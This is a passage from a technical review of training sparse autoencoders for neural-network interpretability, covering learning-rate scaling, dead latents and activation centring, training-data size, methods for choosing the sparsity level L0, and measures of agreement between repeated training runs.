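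They also found that the largest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width. If the limit is 0.0004 at 16,384 latents, it is 0.0002 at 65,536 and 0.00005 at about a million. They searched for good rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to large ones, though their searches were coarse and the individual fits were noisy.

Anthropic also uses scaling laws to set the learning rate. Its suggested default rose from 0.00005 in 2024 to 0.0002 in 2025, but the batch size also grew from at most 4,096 to 32,768. Larger batches have less noisy gradients and usually tolerate a higher rate. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by an outside user, recommends the 2025 recipe to people who have given up on JumpReLU SAEs. The post also notes that the recipe came without benchmarks or a theoretical justification.

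The most common learning rate in recent papers is 0.0003, a standard default for Adam elsewhere in deep learning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it for their synthetic benchmark, *Beyond SAEs* uses it for vision and language models, and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses it for a recommender system. All three hold the rate fixed in their main comparisons while varying the SAE type or sparsity, so 0.0003 looks more like a convention than the result of tuning.

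*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.0003 for GPT-2 models and 0.001 for a Llama model, at every width from about 4,000 to 64,000. By the 1/√n rule, the limit at the largest width is a quarter of the limit at the smallest, so one rate is unlikely to suit both. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses one-thirtieth of the usual rate and leaves any unlisted hyperparameters at a software library's defaults. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches over the learning rate and the sparsity coefficient together for each setting.

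| Work | Learning rate | Batch size | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | searched, then extrapolated | 131,072 | constant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.0002 as a default | 32,768 | decay over the last 20% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 0.0003 | 1,024 | decay over the last third |
| *Beyond SAEs* (language) | 0.0003 | 4,096 | 500 warmup updates, then constant |
| *From Knots to Knobs* | 0.0003, or 0.0001 for selected SAEs | 1,024 | ends when held-out loss stops improving |
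| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | searched for each setting | 16,384 | 500 warmup updates, then decay |
| *Self-Ablating Transformers* | 0.00001 | 4,096 | no warmup |

A reasonable search tries learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 at the smallest width, extends the range if the best value is at either end, and scales the best rate by 1/√n for wider SAEs. Half and double the predicted rate are worth testing at the chosen width before the final run.

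### Dead latents that a learning-rate search can't fix

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64 on language, vision, protein and genome models. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 on each model and kept the SAE with the lowest error. This procedure left under 5% of latents dead on some models and over 95% on others. Within the protein model ESM3, the dead share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

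The cause is a large constant offset in the activations. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If random initialization gives a latent an encoder weight of 0.01 in that coordinate, the offset adds 10 to the latent's input every time. If another latent's weight is −0.01, the offset subtracts 10. The other coordinates contribute a number that rarely exceeds 4, even over 100,000 inputs, so before training begins, the first latent's input is always positive and the second's never is.

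Simon and colleagues measure the severity by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Over 100,000 test inputs, the predicted share of latents that never have a positive input is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the share that never rank in the top 64 is about Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ).

| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
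|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

Across 454 layers of real models, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two observed shares before training.

Training can reverse some of this. Latents that are inactive only because they fall outside the top k often revive as the larger activations shrink. A latent with a permanently negative input can revive only if the SAE's bias learns the offset, and that can take too long. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, the mean activation is a 384-dimensional vector of length 80,000. Even if the offset were spread evenly, each entry of the bias would have to move by about 4,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam can move each entry by only about 100 in 100,000 updates. The surviving latents also learn to reconstruct the offset, which weakens the gradient on the bias.

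The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it provides no gradient to latents with a negative input. At moderate γ, it kept more latents from dying during training, but in the worst cases at least 75% were still dead.

The remedy is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 detected 73. On synthetic data with γ = 40, centring raised MMCS with the true features from 0.38 to 0.97.

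The best centre is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, because a few extreme tokens can distort the mean. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, before training, 55% of latents were dead without centring, 89% with centring on the mean, and none with centring on the geometric median. Bricken and colleagues initialised their bias at the geometric median in 2023, but later recipes often dropped this step. In a guide to training SAEs, Stevens advises against worrying about the mean because the bias can learn it. This advice is reasonable for GPT-2, where γ is below 1, but not for AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15.

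Centring failed on one of the models, Evo1, a genome model in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those directions are selected nearly every time, and 58% of latents were still dead after training. PCA whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, eliminated dead latents before training. It also changes which errors count most, so losses before and after whitening aren't comparable.

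High learning rates and strong penalties can still kill latents in a centred SAE. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so when a centred SAE trained on a language model has many dead latents, the training settings are usually the cause. Besides the learning rate, Bricken and colleagues list small batches, repeated data and too many tokens from the same text as causes. Gao and colleagues found that starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction prevents many deaths. Anthropic's 2025 recipe adds a very small penalty on latents that don't fire, and sets each encoder bias so that all latents fire at the same rate at the start of training.

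### What more training data buys

Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations without repeating any, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this data is necessary. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

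Reconstruction came close to the reference very early. One measure is how much of the language model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where the original activations score 1 and zeros score 0. An L1 SAE on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. That difference looks small, but the shortfall from 1 fell by more than a quarter, from 0.007 to 0.005. Scores on this scale are close together because zeros damage the model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 0.982, yet its reconstructions reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

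Training on more data didn't consistently improve scores on other tasks. In the same example, accuracy at detecting a concept with one latent rose from 0.756 to 0.805. But across all the SAEs, those trained on less data sometimes scored better, especially on absorption and on how well a language model could describe their latents.

The latents themselves kept changing. Ghosh and colleagues matched each SAE's latents one to one with those of the 500-million-token SAE. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same partner latent.

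| Tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

When the match was weaker, the two latents often represented different concepts. For example, one latent that fired on medical terms after 5 million tokens was matched with one that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

The highest percentage to expect is unclear, because even two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens wouldn't match perfectly. The percentages may also be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latents have the same position in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from data alone. The paper describes a fixed number of updates but also says that each activation was used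 once, and both can't be true with a fixed batch size. If each activation was used once, the smallest runs made only about 2,400 updates, less than half of the 5,000 over which the L1 penalty warms up.

Training on a few tens of millions of tokens may be enough to compare reconstruction errors, but not to treat individual latents as findings.

### How undertraining distorts other choices

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge tends to grow as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE 16 times as wide needs about 6 times as many tokens. If both SAEs train on only enough tokens for the narrower one, the wider one ends up with more dead latents and more directions close to random, which are easy to mistake for signs that it is too wide. Conjecture suspected that its first SAEs for a language model had this problem.

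A rare feature that appears once in every 10 million tokens appears only about 10 times in a training run of 100 million tokens. No learning rate can make up for so few examples, so the run can't be used to tell whether a wider SAE would have learned the feature.

Sparsity comparisons have a similar bias. With the same width and data, latents in a TopK SAE with k = 16 fire a quarter as often on average as those with k = 64, so they get less training. With a fixed L1 coefficient λ, L0 can also keep falling during training. In the Gemma example, L0 fell from 1,400 after 5 million tokens to 1,290 after 500 million, so a λ tuned to reach a target L0 in a short pilot would give a lower L0 in the full run.

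One way to check for undertraining is to retrain the losing candidate on twice as many tokens, with the learning-rate decay moved to the end of the longer run. If its score changes by more than the gap between the candidates, that gap is not yet evidence that one width or L0 is better than another.

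## Choosing the sparsity level

Once the width and learning rate are set, the remaining choice is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Researchers disagree about whether L0 has a right value. Many treat it as a matter of preference, since lowering it gives shorter descriptions but less accurate reconstructions. Others argue that an SAE learns the wrong directions if its L0 is far from the average number of features actually present per input.

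### Is there a correct L0?

Reconstruction error falls smoothly as L0 rises, so no point on a plot of the two stands out as correct, which encourages people to see a free trade-off. The broadest evidence for choosing L0 by intended use comes from *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) scored more than 200 SAEs on a range of tasks. They found no ideal configuration, because the best SAE depended on the task. In a 2025 update, they trained SAEs with an L0 from about 20 to about 640. Scores generally rose with L0 on one test, which edits latents to make a language model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. For a wide Matryoshka SAE, they suggest that an L0 of 50 to 150 may do well across many tasks.

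Human limits are another reason to keep L0 low. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat a low L0 as a requirement in its own right, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms even if each term is clear. On a 20-token prompt, an SAE with an L0 of 32 produces 640 active values to look through, and one with an L0 of 200 produces 4,000.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject the idea that any sufficiently low L0 is acceptable. They proved for simple cases that mixing correlated features lowers the error when fewer latents may fire than there are features present. They expect this mixing to harm steering, in which someone adds a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a "dog" latent also contains parts of "cat", "bird" and "fish", adding it produces a combination that no token in the training data would have. A negative amount of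 some feature in the latent may not correspond to any concept. They suspect this partly explains why steering with SAEs has often disappointed.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. On SynthSAEBench, where the features are known, the best L0 was about 20 for detecting features and 25 for recovering their directions, while the true L0 was 34. These three values differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the L0s of the SAEs in *SAEBench* span a factor of about 30. If language models are similar, the intended use can be a reason to choose one nearby L0 over another, but not to choose one that is several times too low.

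### Overlap between decoder directions

To find the right region without ground truth, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much an SAE's decoder directions overlap. For n latents with decoder directions rᵢ, the decoder pairwise cosine similarity is

c_dec = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} |cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)|

This is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. The idea is that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes the same common features into many latents, which makes those latents more alike.

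Suppose three latents should point along u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are at right angles to one another and to a fourth feature, g. An SAE mixes some of g into each latent:

rᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) uᵢ + γᵢ g

The square root keeps the direction at length 1. Since the four features are at right angles, only the g parts contribute to the overlap between two latents, so cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) = γᵢγⱼ. In this example, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.3 and γ₃ = −0.2. The negative value represents a feature that rarely appears with g.

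| Pair | Cosine, correct SAE | Cosine, mixed SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| c_dec | 0 | 0.07 |

Without absolute values, the mixed SAE would average −0.01, which would nearly hide the mixing. If g also had its own latent, the three mixed latents would overlap with it by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and c_dec would rise to about 0.17.

The paper proves that c_dec is higher than for the correct SAE whenever a shared feature enters at least two latents. But the proof assumes that all features are at right angles, so that the correct SAE scores exactly zero. In a language model, superposition forces features to overlap. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.0166, and mixing has to raise c_dec above that background to be detectable. If every latent contained the same extra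 feature with γ = 0.3, c_dec would rise to more than five times the background. With γ = 0.1, it would rise only to 0.0185.

A model may also store related features, such as "dog" and "cat", as similar directions. A correct SAE has to reproduce that similarity, so the SAE with the lowest c_dec may not be the correct one. The proof compares a clean set of latents with a mixed one but doesn't model training, so we need experiments to determine whether c_dec is lowest at the true L0.

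Some errors don't affect c_dec. In the earlier example with colours and shapes, the four combination latents are the four original directions turned by 45 degrees, so both sets have the same c_dec. Duplicate latents barely raise it. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so even if every latent had an exact duplicate, the 16,384 duplicate pairs would add only 0.00003 to the average.

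### Running the sweep

The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values, keeping the width and training length fixed, and plot c_dec against L0. Seven or eight runs cover the plausible range, say from 10 to 1,000, if each L0 is about twice the previous one. Computing c_dec requires only the decoder matrix, not labels or further data.

BatchTopK SAEs are the easiest to use because the trainer sets L0 directly. For JumpReLU and L1 SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts the sparsity coefficient to bring L0 to a target. After each batch, it compares a smoothed estimate of L0 with the target and changes the coefficient by at most 0.03%, so doubling the coefficient takes at least 2,300 updates. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the controller makes its adjustments a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting.

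It is sensible to leave dead latents out of the average, although the published code includes them. If half the latents are dead and still point in random directions, only a quarter of all pairs consist of two live latents, so the dead ones would hide most of the mixing. This matters most at the low end of the sweep. On SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, and Matryoshka SAEs had many more. (These latents did still fire now and then, but too rarely for the training code to count them as alive.)

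A hypothetical sweep might give these values:

| L0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_dec | 0.0340 | 0.0280 | 0.0230 | 0.0205 | 0.0203 | 0.0206 |

As L0 decreases, c_dec stays almost flat until 200 and then climbs. The bend at 200 is the "elbow". The minimum is at 400, but a difference of 0.0002 could easily come from the random seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the elbow for language models but give no formula for finding it. One workable rule is to train SAEs with a few different seeds at one setting, measure how much c_dec varies, and choose the lowest L0 whose c_dec is within that variation of the minimum.

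### Evidence from toy and language models

In the 50-feature toy model described earlier, c_dec, averaged over five seeds, was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the researchers represented the same features in only 40 dimensions, forcing the features to overlap, the minimum was still at roughly 11.

For language models there is no true L0 to compare with, so they used sparse probing. This trains a classifier to predict a labelled property of the text from only a few latents, in most of these tests 16. If latents match the model's features, a few should be enough. The benchmark has over 100 such tasks. (How far sparse probing can itself be trusted is a separate question.)

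| Model and layer | SAE type | Shape of the c_dec curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | elbow near 200, then a long shallow stretch that contains the minimum |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | elbow near 200, with a clear minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | minimum around 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | minimum around 250–300 |

In each case, probing scores were highest near the elbow. The SAEs for Gemma's layer 5 and for Llama had 32,768 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, while those for layer 12 were trained on a billion.

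The agreement is encouraging, but the rule for reading the curve changed. The right L0 was at the minimum in the toy model but at the elbow in the language models. On layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum would have given a different L0. An elbow has no exact position, so a reader who already knows the probing scores has some freedom to place it where those scores peak.

The evidence is strongest at low L0, where c_dec was high and probing performance was poor in every sweep. The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially ones that are too low, and as one signal among several. They tested only a few layers, and c_dec matched probing less closely at high L0. They think the case for c_dec is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

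Some of those models have the large constant offsets described in the discussion of dead latents. If the SAE's bias hasn't absorbed the offset, many latents will each reconstruct part of it. They will then share a direction, and c_dec will probably be high for a reason unrelated to L0. Centring the activations first should prevent this.

If these estimates are right, most public SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, have an L0 below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250. But the listed SAEs vary in model, layer and width, so an L0 of 80 could be right for some, and nobody has run the sweep for most of these layers.

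### Measures that favour a lower L0

No one outside the original team appears to have published a test of c_dec. SynthSAEBench would be a harder test than the toy model, because its features overlap, form hierarchies and outnumber the latents, but its published results don't include c_dec. Absorption would make the results of such a test harder to interpret. If three breed latents each combine their own breed's direction with an equal amount of the "dog" direction, every pair of them has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so c_dec could rise at low L0 because of absorption as well as mixing.

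Zhang and Wang provide related evidence from a comparison of more than 600 SAEs. They measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input. On GPT-2 Small, a lower L0 was associated with more concentrated activity in 17 of 18 combinations of width and SAE type. The most dominant quarter of latents also did worse on two measures. When a language model used a written description of a latent to rank three texts by how strongly they activate it, it got the order right 61.8% of the time for this quarter and 64.1% for the rest. Latents in this quarter also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, counting pairs of decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

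This is consistent with a low L0 forcing a few latents to represent what many would otherwise represent, but doesn't establish it. Lowering L0 removes the weakest activations first, which alone could concentrate activity even in an SAE with perfect latents. The count of near-duplicates is still useful alongside c_dec, which can't detect them.

Other measures favour fewer active latents. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on three image models and scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The average score fell as k rose for every model and dataset. For a vision transformer on the ImageNet photo collection, it fell from 0.35 at k = 32 to 0.24 at 64 and 0.16 at 128. Taken at face value, these scores favour k = 32 over 128, and a lower k might be better still.

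But a measure like this can fall as k rises, however good the latents are. The clearest example is class purity, another score from the same paper, which is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 in each class. At k = 32, the average latent fires on 50,000 × 32/8,192, or about 195 images, so its purity is at most 26% even if it fires on every image in its class. At k = 128, it fires on about 781 images, and the limit is 6.4%. The measured averages for the vision transformer were 24% and 6.5%. An average over latents can slightly exceed the second limit because some latents fire less often than others. Much of the fall in purity therefore comes simply from each latent firing on more images. Class purity would also penalize a latent for "fur", which should fire on hundreds of images from many classes.

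The similarity score probably has some of the same bias, since a larger group of images is usually more varied. Jacquier and colleagues mainly compare scores between training methods at the same k, where this bias matters less.

Agreement between training runs also suggests using fewer active latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), latents from different runs on Pythia-160M matched less well as the number of active latents rose. Description length cannot determine the best L0 for a given width, because it compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes the error.

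### When one L0 doesn't suit every latent

Decoder projection histograms show more detail than c_dec. They plot the dot products of many activations with every decoder direction, whether or not the latent fires. Most inputs don't contain a given latent's feature, so if the latent's decoder direction contains only that feature, their projections onto it are close to zero. If the direction also contains an unrelated feature g with weight 0.3, an input with g at strength 10 has a projection of 3, even when the latent's own feature is absent. When many latents contain positive or negative amounts of other features, the peak around zero becomes wider.

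On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found wide peaks at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and a much narrower one at 200. At 750, the peak was narrower still, but a separate hump appeared at projections above 10. They suspect that some latents became cleaner than at 200 while others became more mixed. If so, an L0 of 750 is too low for some latents and too high for others.

This can happen because a BatchTopK SAE uses one firing threshold for every latent after training. Suppose the threshold is 1. A latent whose feature usually has strength 0.8 doesn't fire on most inputs that contain the feature, while a latent that picks up interference of strength 1.2 fires when it shouldn't. Raising the threshold helps the second latent but hurts the first, so no average number of active latents fixes both errors.

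A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. At high L0, c_dec rose much less in JumpReLU SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs did much better at sparse probing. Their thresholds also became more varied as L0 rose, which fits the explanation that each latent was adjusting separately. When the right L0 is uncertain, overshooting it is therefore less risky with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK.

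The toy model suggests that JumpReLU could also help find the right L0. When the researchers trained with Anthropic's 2025 method, which lets the thresholds and the other weights adapt to one another, L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. This plateau resembles the flat stretch in the L1 term on Conjecture's synthetic data, and probably has the same explanation.

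A plateau in a plot of L0 against the coefficient could thus be another sign of the right L0, and looking for one takes no extra work if the sweep uses JumpReLU. The plateau appears only if the trainer varies the coefficient directly, because a controller that forces L0 to a target would hide it. But Conjecture's flat stretch was much less clear on a real language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed their plateau only on the toy data.

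### Narrower SAEs need a lower L0

A narrow SAE can't represent every feature, so it should have fewer active latents than there are features present in the input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by training SAEs with 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features. Such an SAE should reduce its error most by learning the 25 most common features. Each input contains 7.6 of those on average, compared with 11 of all 50. c_dec was lowest when about 7.6 latents were active, and the latents were also cleanest there, although they still contained parts of the 25 missing features because of hedging.

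The same reasoning gives the L0 of 25 on SynthSAEBench, where the SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features and Chanin assumes they learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. The target L0 falls more slowly than the number of latents because the features that drop out are rare. Halving the number of latents lowered the target by 31% in the toy model, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the target by 26% on SynthSAEBench.

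This calculation isn't possible for a language model because nobody knows its feature frequencies, but it does suggest where to search when the width changes. If the elbow is at 200 with 32,768 latents, a search with 8,192 latents might start around 150 and include values on both sides. The estimate of 200 for Gemma therefore shouldn't be reused unchanged for an SAE with a very different number of latents.

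### Approach the target from above

Setting L0 too low early in training can cause errors that persist after L0 is corrected. In another toy experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 steadily during the first 25,000 updates and then held it at the true value of 11 for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

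When L0 rises from 2, the SAE has already learned mixtures of features, and small changes to the weights apparently don't undo them. Training doesn't push an SAE with too high an L0 to mix features, because the correct features already reconstruct the data. The experiment doesn't prove that the damage is permanent, since the SAE had only 5,000 updates at the correct L0 and might have recovered with more.

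If L0 has to change during training, this is a reason to start high and reduce it. Many recipes for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs already do this by gradually increasing the sparsity coefficient, because L0 is highest while the penalty is weak. The same concern applies to taking a public SAE with an L0 of 30 and continuing its training at 200. Training a new one from random weights takes longer but avoids starting from mixed latents.

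### Tuning L0 during training

A sweep of seven or eight full runs is expensive, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the minimum of c_dec within a single run. Their procedure starts with L0 too high. Every 100 updates it changes L0 by a small amount δ and compares c_dec, averaged over ten updates to reduce noise, with its value at the previous check. The estimated slope is

slope = (new c_dec − old c_dec) / δ

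A positive slope means that c_dec is higher at higher L0, so L0 should come down. The procedure passes the slope to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts L0 as if it were one of the SAE's weights. The researchers also shift the slope by 10% of its size to push L0 gently downwards across flat stretches. (In the printed formula, they subtract this amount. With an optimiser that minimises c_dec, subtracting would push L0 upwards, so the sign is probably a slip.)

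The procedure worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because the curve is nearly flat above the right L0, so the slope there is small compared with the noise. After L0 changes, c_dec takes many updates to respond, so the procedure can keep lowering L0 past the elbow, and too low an L0 does lasting damage. The result also depended heavily on five hyperparameters that the user has to choose in place of L0: the starting L0, the size of the downward push, the optimiser's learning rate, and the smallest and largest allowed values of δ.

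### Setting the number of latents for each input

A different approach is to calculate how much activity each input should have. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from the Pythagorean theorem. If an activation z is a sum of features at right angles, each of length 1 and with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then

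‖z‖² = f₁² + f₂² + …

The known length of the activation, ‖z‖, therefore equals the unknown length of the list of true strengths. The top-AFA SAE (for "approximate feature activation") sorts its latents by value and adds them from largest to smallest until their combined length is as close as possible to ‖z‖.

Suppose two activations both have length 5. For the first, the largest latent values are 4, 3, 1 and 1. The first two have a combined length of √(16 + 9) = 5, so the SAE keeps two latents. For the second, the values are 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The first five have a combined length of √(9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 5, so the SAE keeps five. No one has to choose k, and a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one.

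The equation holds exactly only for features at right angles. For features that overlap, the paper proves that the squared length of the list of strengths lies between ‖z‖²/(1 + ε(n − 1)) and ‖z‖²/(1 − ε(n − 1)), where ε is the largest overlap between two decoder directions and n is the number of latents. The upper limit is meaningful only if ε(n − 1) is below 1. The paper's SAEs have 12,288 latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, so by the earlier Welch bound ε is at least about 0.035 and ε(n − 1) is at least 429. The theorem therefore gives no upper limit here, and the method relies on positive and negative overlaps roughly cancelling.

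It also has a setting that controls L0 indirectly. The training loss includes the squared difference between the two lengths, (‖f‖ − ‖z‖)², with a weight that someone has to choose. These are results for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small:

| SAE | Setting | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | k = 32 | 32 | 0.063 |
| BatchTopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | k = 512 | 512 | 0.0080 |
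| BatchTopK | k = 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.00017 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |

Changing the weight on top-AFA's auxiliary loss by a factor of eight moved L0 from 315 to 2,344, so users still have to choose a hyperparameter that affects sparsity. Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32, a common value for auxiliary losses, and leave open why other weights do worse. At that weight, top-AFA matches the lowest BatchTopK error but uses about twice as many active latents. At its sparsest setting, top-AFA has twice the error of a BatchTopK SAE that uses a tenth as many active latents.

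An L0 of 2,037 is also hard to call sparse when the activation has 768 dimensions. With about as many active latents as dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct almost any activation, whatever its decoder directions are. That would explain why the BatchTopK error falls nearly fiftyfold between an L0 of 512 and 1,024. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this kind of bend in their error curves, but here it reflects the number of dimensions and can't be used to estimate the number of features.

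*SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns the number of active latents for each input during training, using a smooth version of the TopK selection. It argues that a fixed k adds noise to simple inputs and leaves out structure in complicated ones. This is a good reason to let the number vary, as BatchTopK also does, but it doesn't determine what the average should be. If reconstruction error drives the learned number, training can still reward mixtures of features whenever that number is too low.

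## Checking whether repeated training runs find the same features

Two SAEs whose training runs differ only in their random seed can differ in more than half of their latents. If the activations determined a single set of features, both runs should learn the same latents, though in a different order. Some researchers choose hyperparameters by training several SAEs at each width and L0 and preferring the setting at which the runs agree most.

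Comparing repeated runs relies on the same argument as Conjecture's comparison of SAEs of different widths. Runs that recover the network's features must resemble one another, while runs that fail should fail in different ways, depending on their initialization. Agreement between runs would then be good evidence that they have found the network's features.

### Shared mistakes and multiple right answers

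Runs can also learn the same wrong features. Suppose that, in the earlier SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire, feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs, feature 2 alone on 40%, and both on 30%. Error is lowest when the latent for feature 1 is tilted 32 degrees towards feature 2. Every run that reaches this minimum learns the same tilted latent, so the runs agree perfectly, but their MCC with the true features is only 0.93. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low.

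Two runs can also find different features without either being wrong. If a group of features lies in one plane, a few directions spread around that plane can reproduce every point in it, and many different choices of directions work equally well.

Surplus latents have a similar effect. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 latents had an MCC of 0.95 with the 80 true features, but only 0.77 with one another. Part of this gap arises because the first score averages over only the 80 best-matched latents, while the second averages over all 160. If 80 latents agreed across runs at 0.95, an average of 0.59 for the other 80 would bring the overall score down to 0.77.

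Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if both runs use the same objective, have enough data, and reach the optimum, and if all optimal SAEs have the same latents. The last condition is doubtful. Even if it holds, the theorem guarantees only that the runs agree, and they could agree on the tilted latent described above.

Researchers faced the same problem with disentangled representations, in which each number should track one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning these without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data. Their experiments also suggested that one can't identify well-disentangled models without labels.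 In 2020, Duan and colleagues proposed ranking such models by how well independently trained copies agree. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so the target was unclear even with labels.

Sparsity is the main assumption behind SAEs. Repeated runs may agree because sparsity singles out either the network's features or some other compact description of the activations.

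### How to measure agreement

1. Train at least three SAEs at each setting, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data.
2. For each pair of SAEs, match the decoder directions one to one, as for MCC. The standard method for this is called the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Report the mean similarity of the matched pairs and the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. Give both figures for all latents and for live latents only.
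4. Repeat the comparison after applying one random rotation to all the directions in one SAE. This keeps the angles within that SAE but destroys any real correspondence, so it gives the score expected by chance.

Song and colleagues call the mean similarity PW-MCC. It is the MCC from earlier, with a second SAE in place of the true features.

Suppose two runs have three latents each, with these similarities:

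| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The best one-to-one matching is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The mean similarity is 0.72, and two of the three pairs pass the threshold. MMCS would match both A1 and A2 to B1, which would raise the mean to 0.88 and bring all three matches above the threshold. The difference is usually small in real SAEs, where most latents have different closest matches, so MMCS, which takes less compute, is good enough for a first look.

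A threshold of 0.7 is loose, since it allows two directions to differ by about 45 degrees. A latent halfway between two features at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that requires both a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction to match. Ghosh and colleagues later adopted the same rule.

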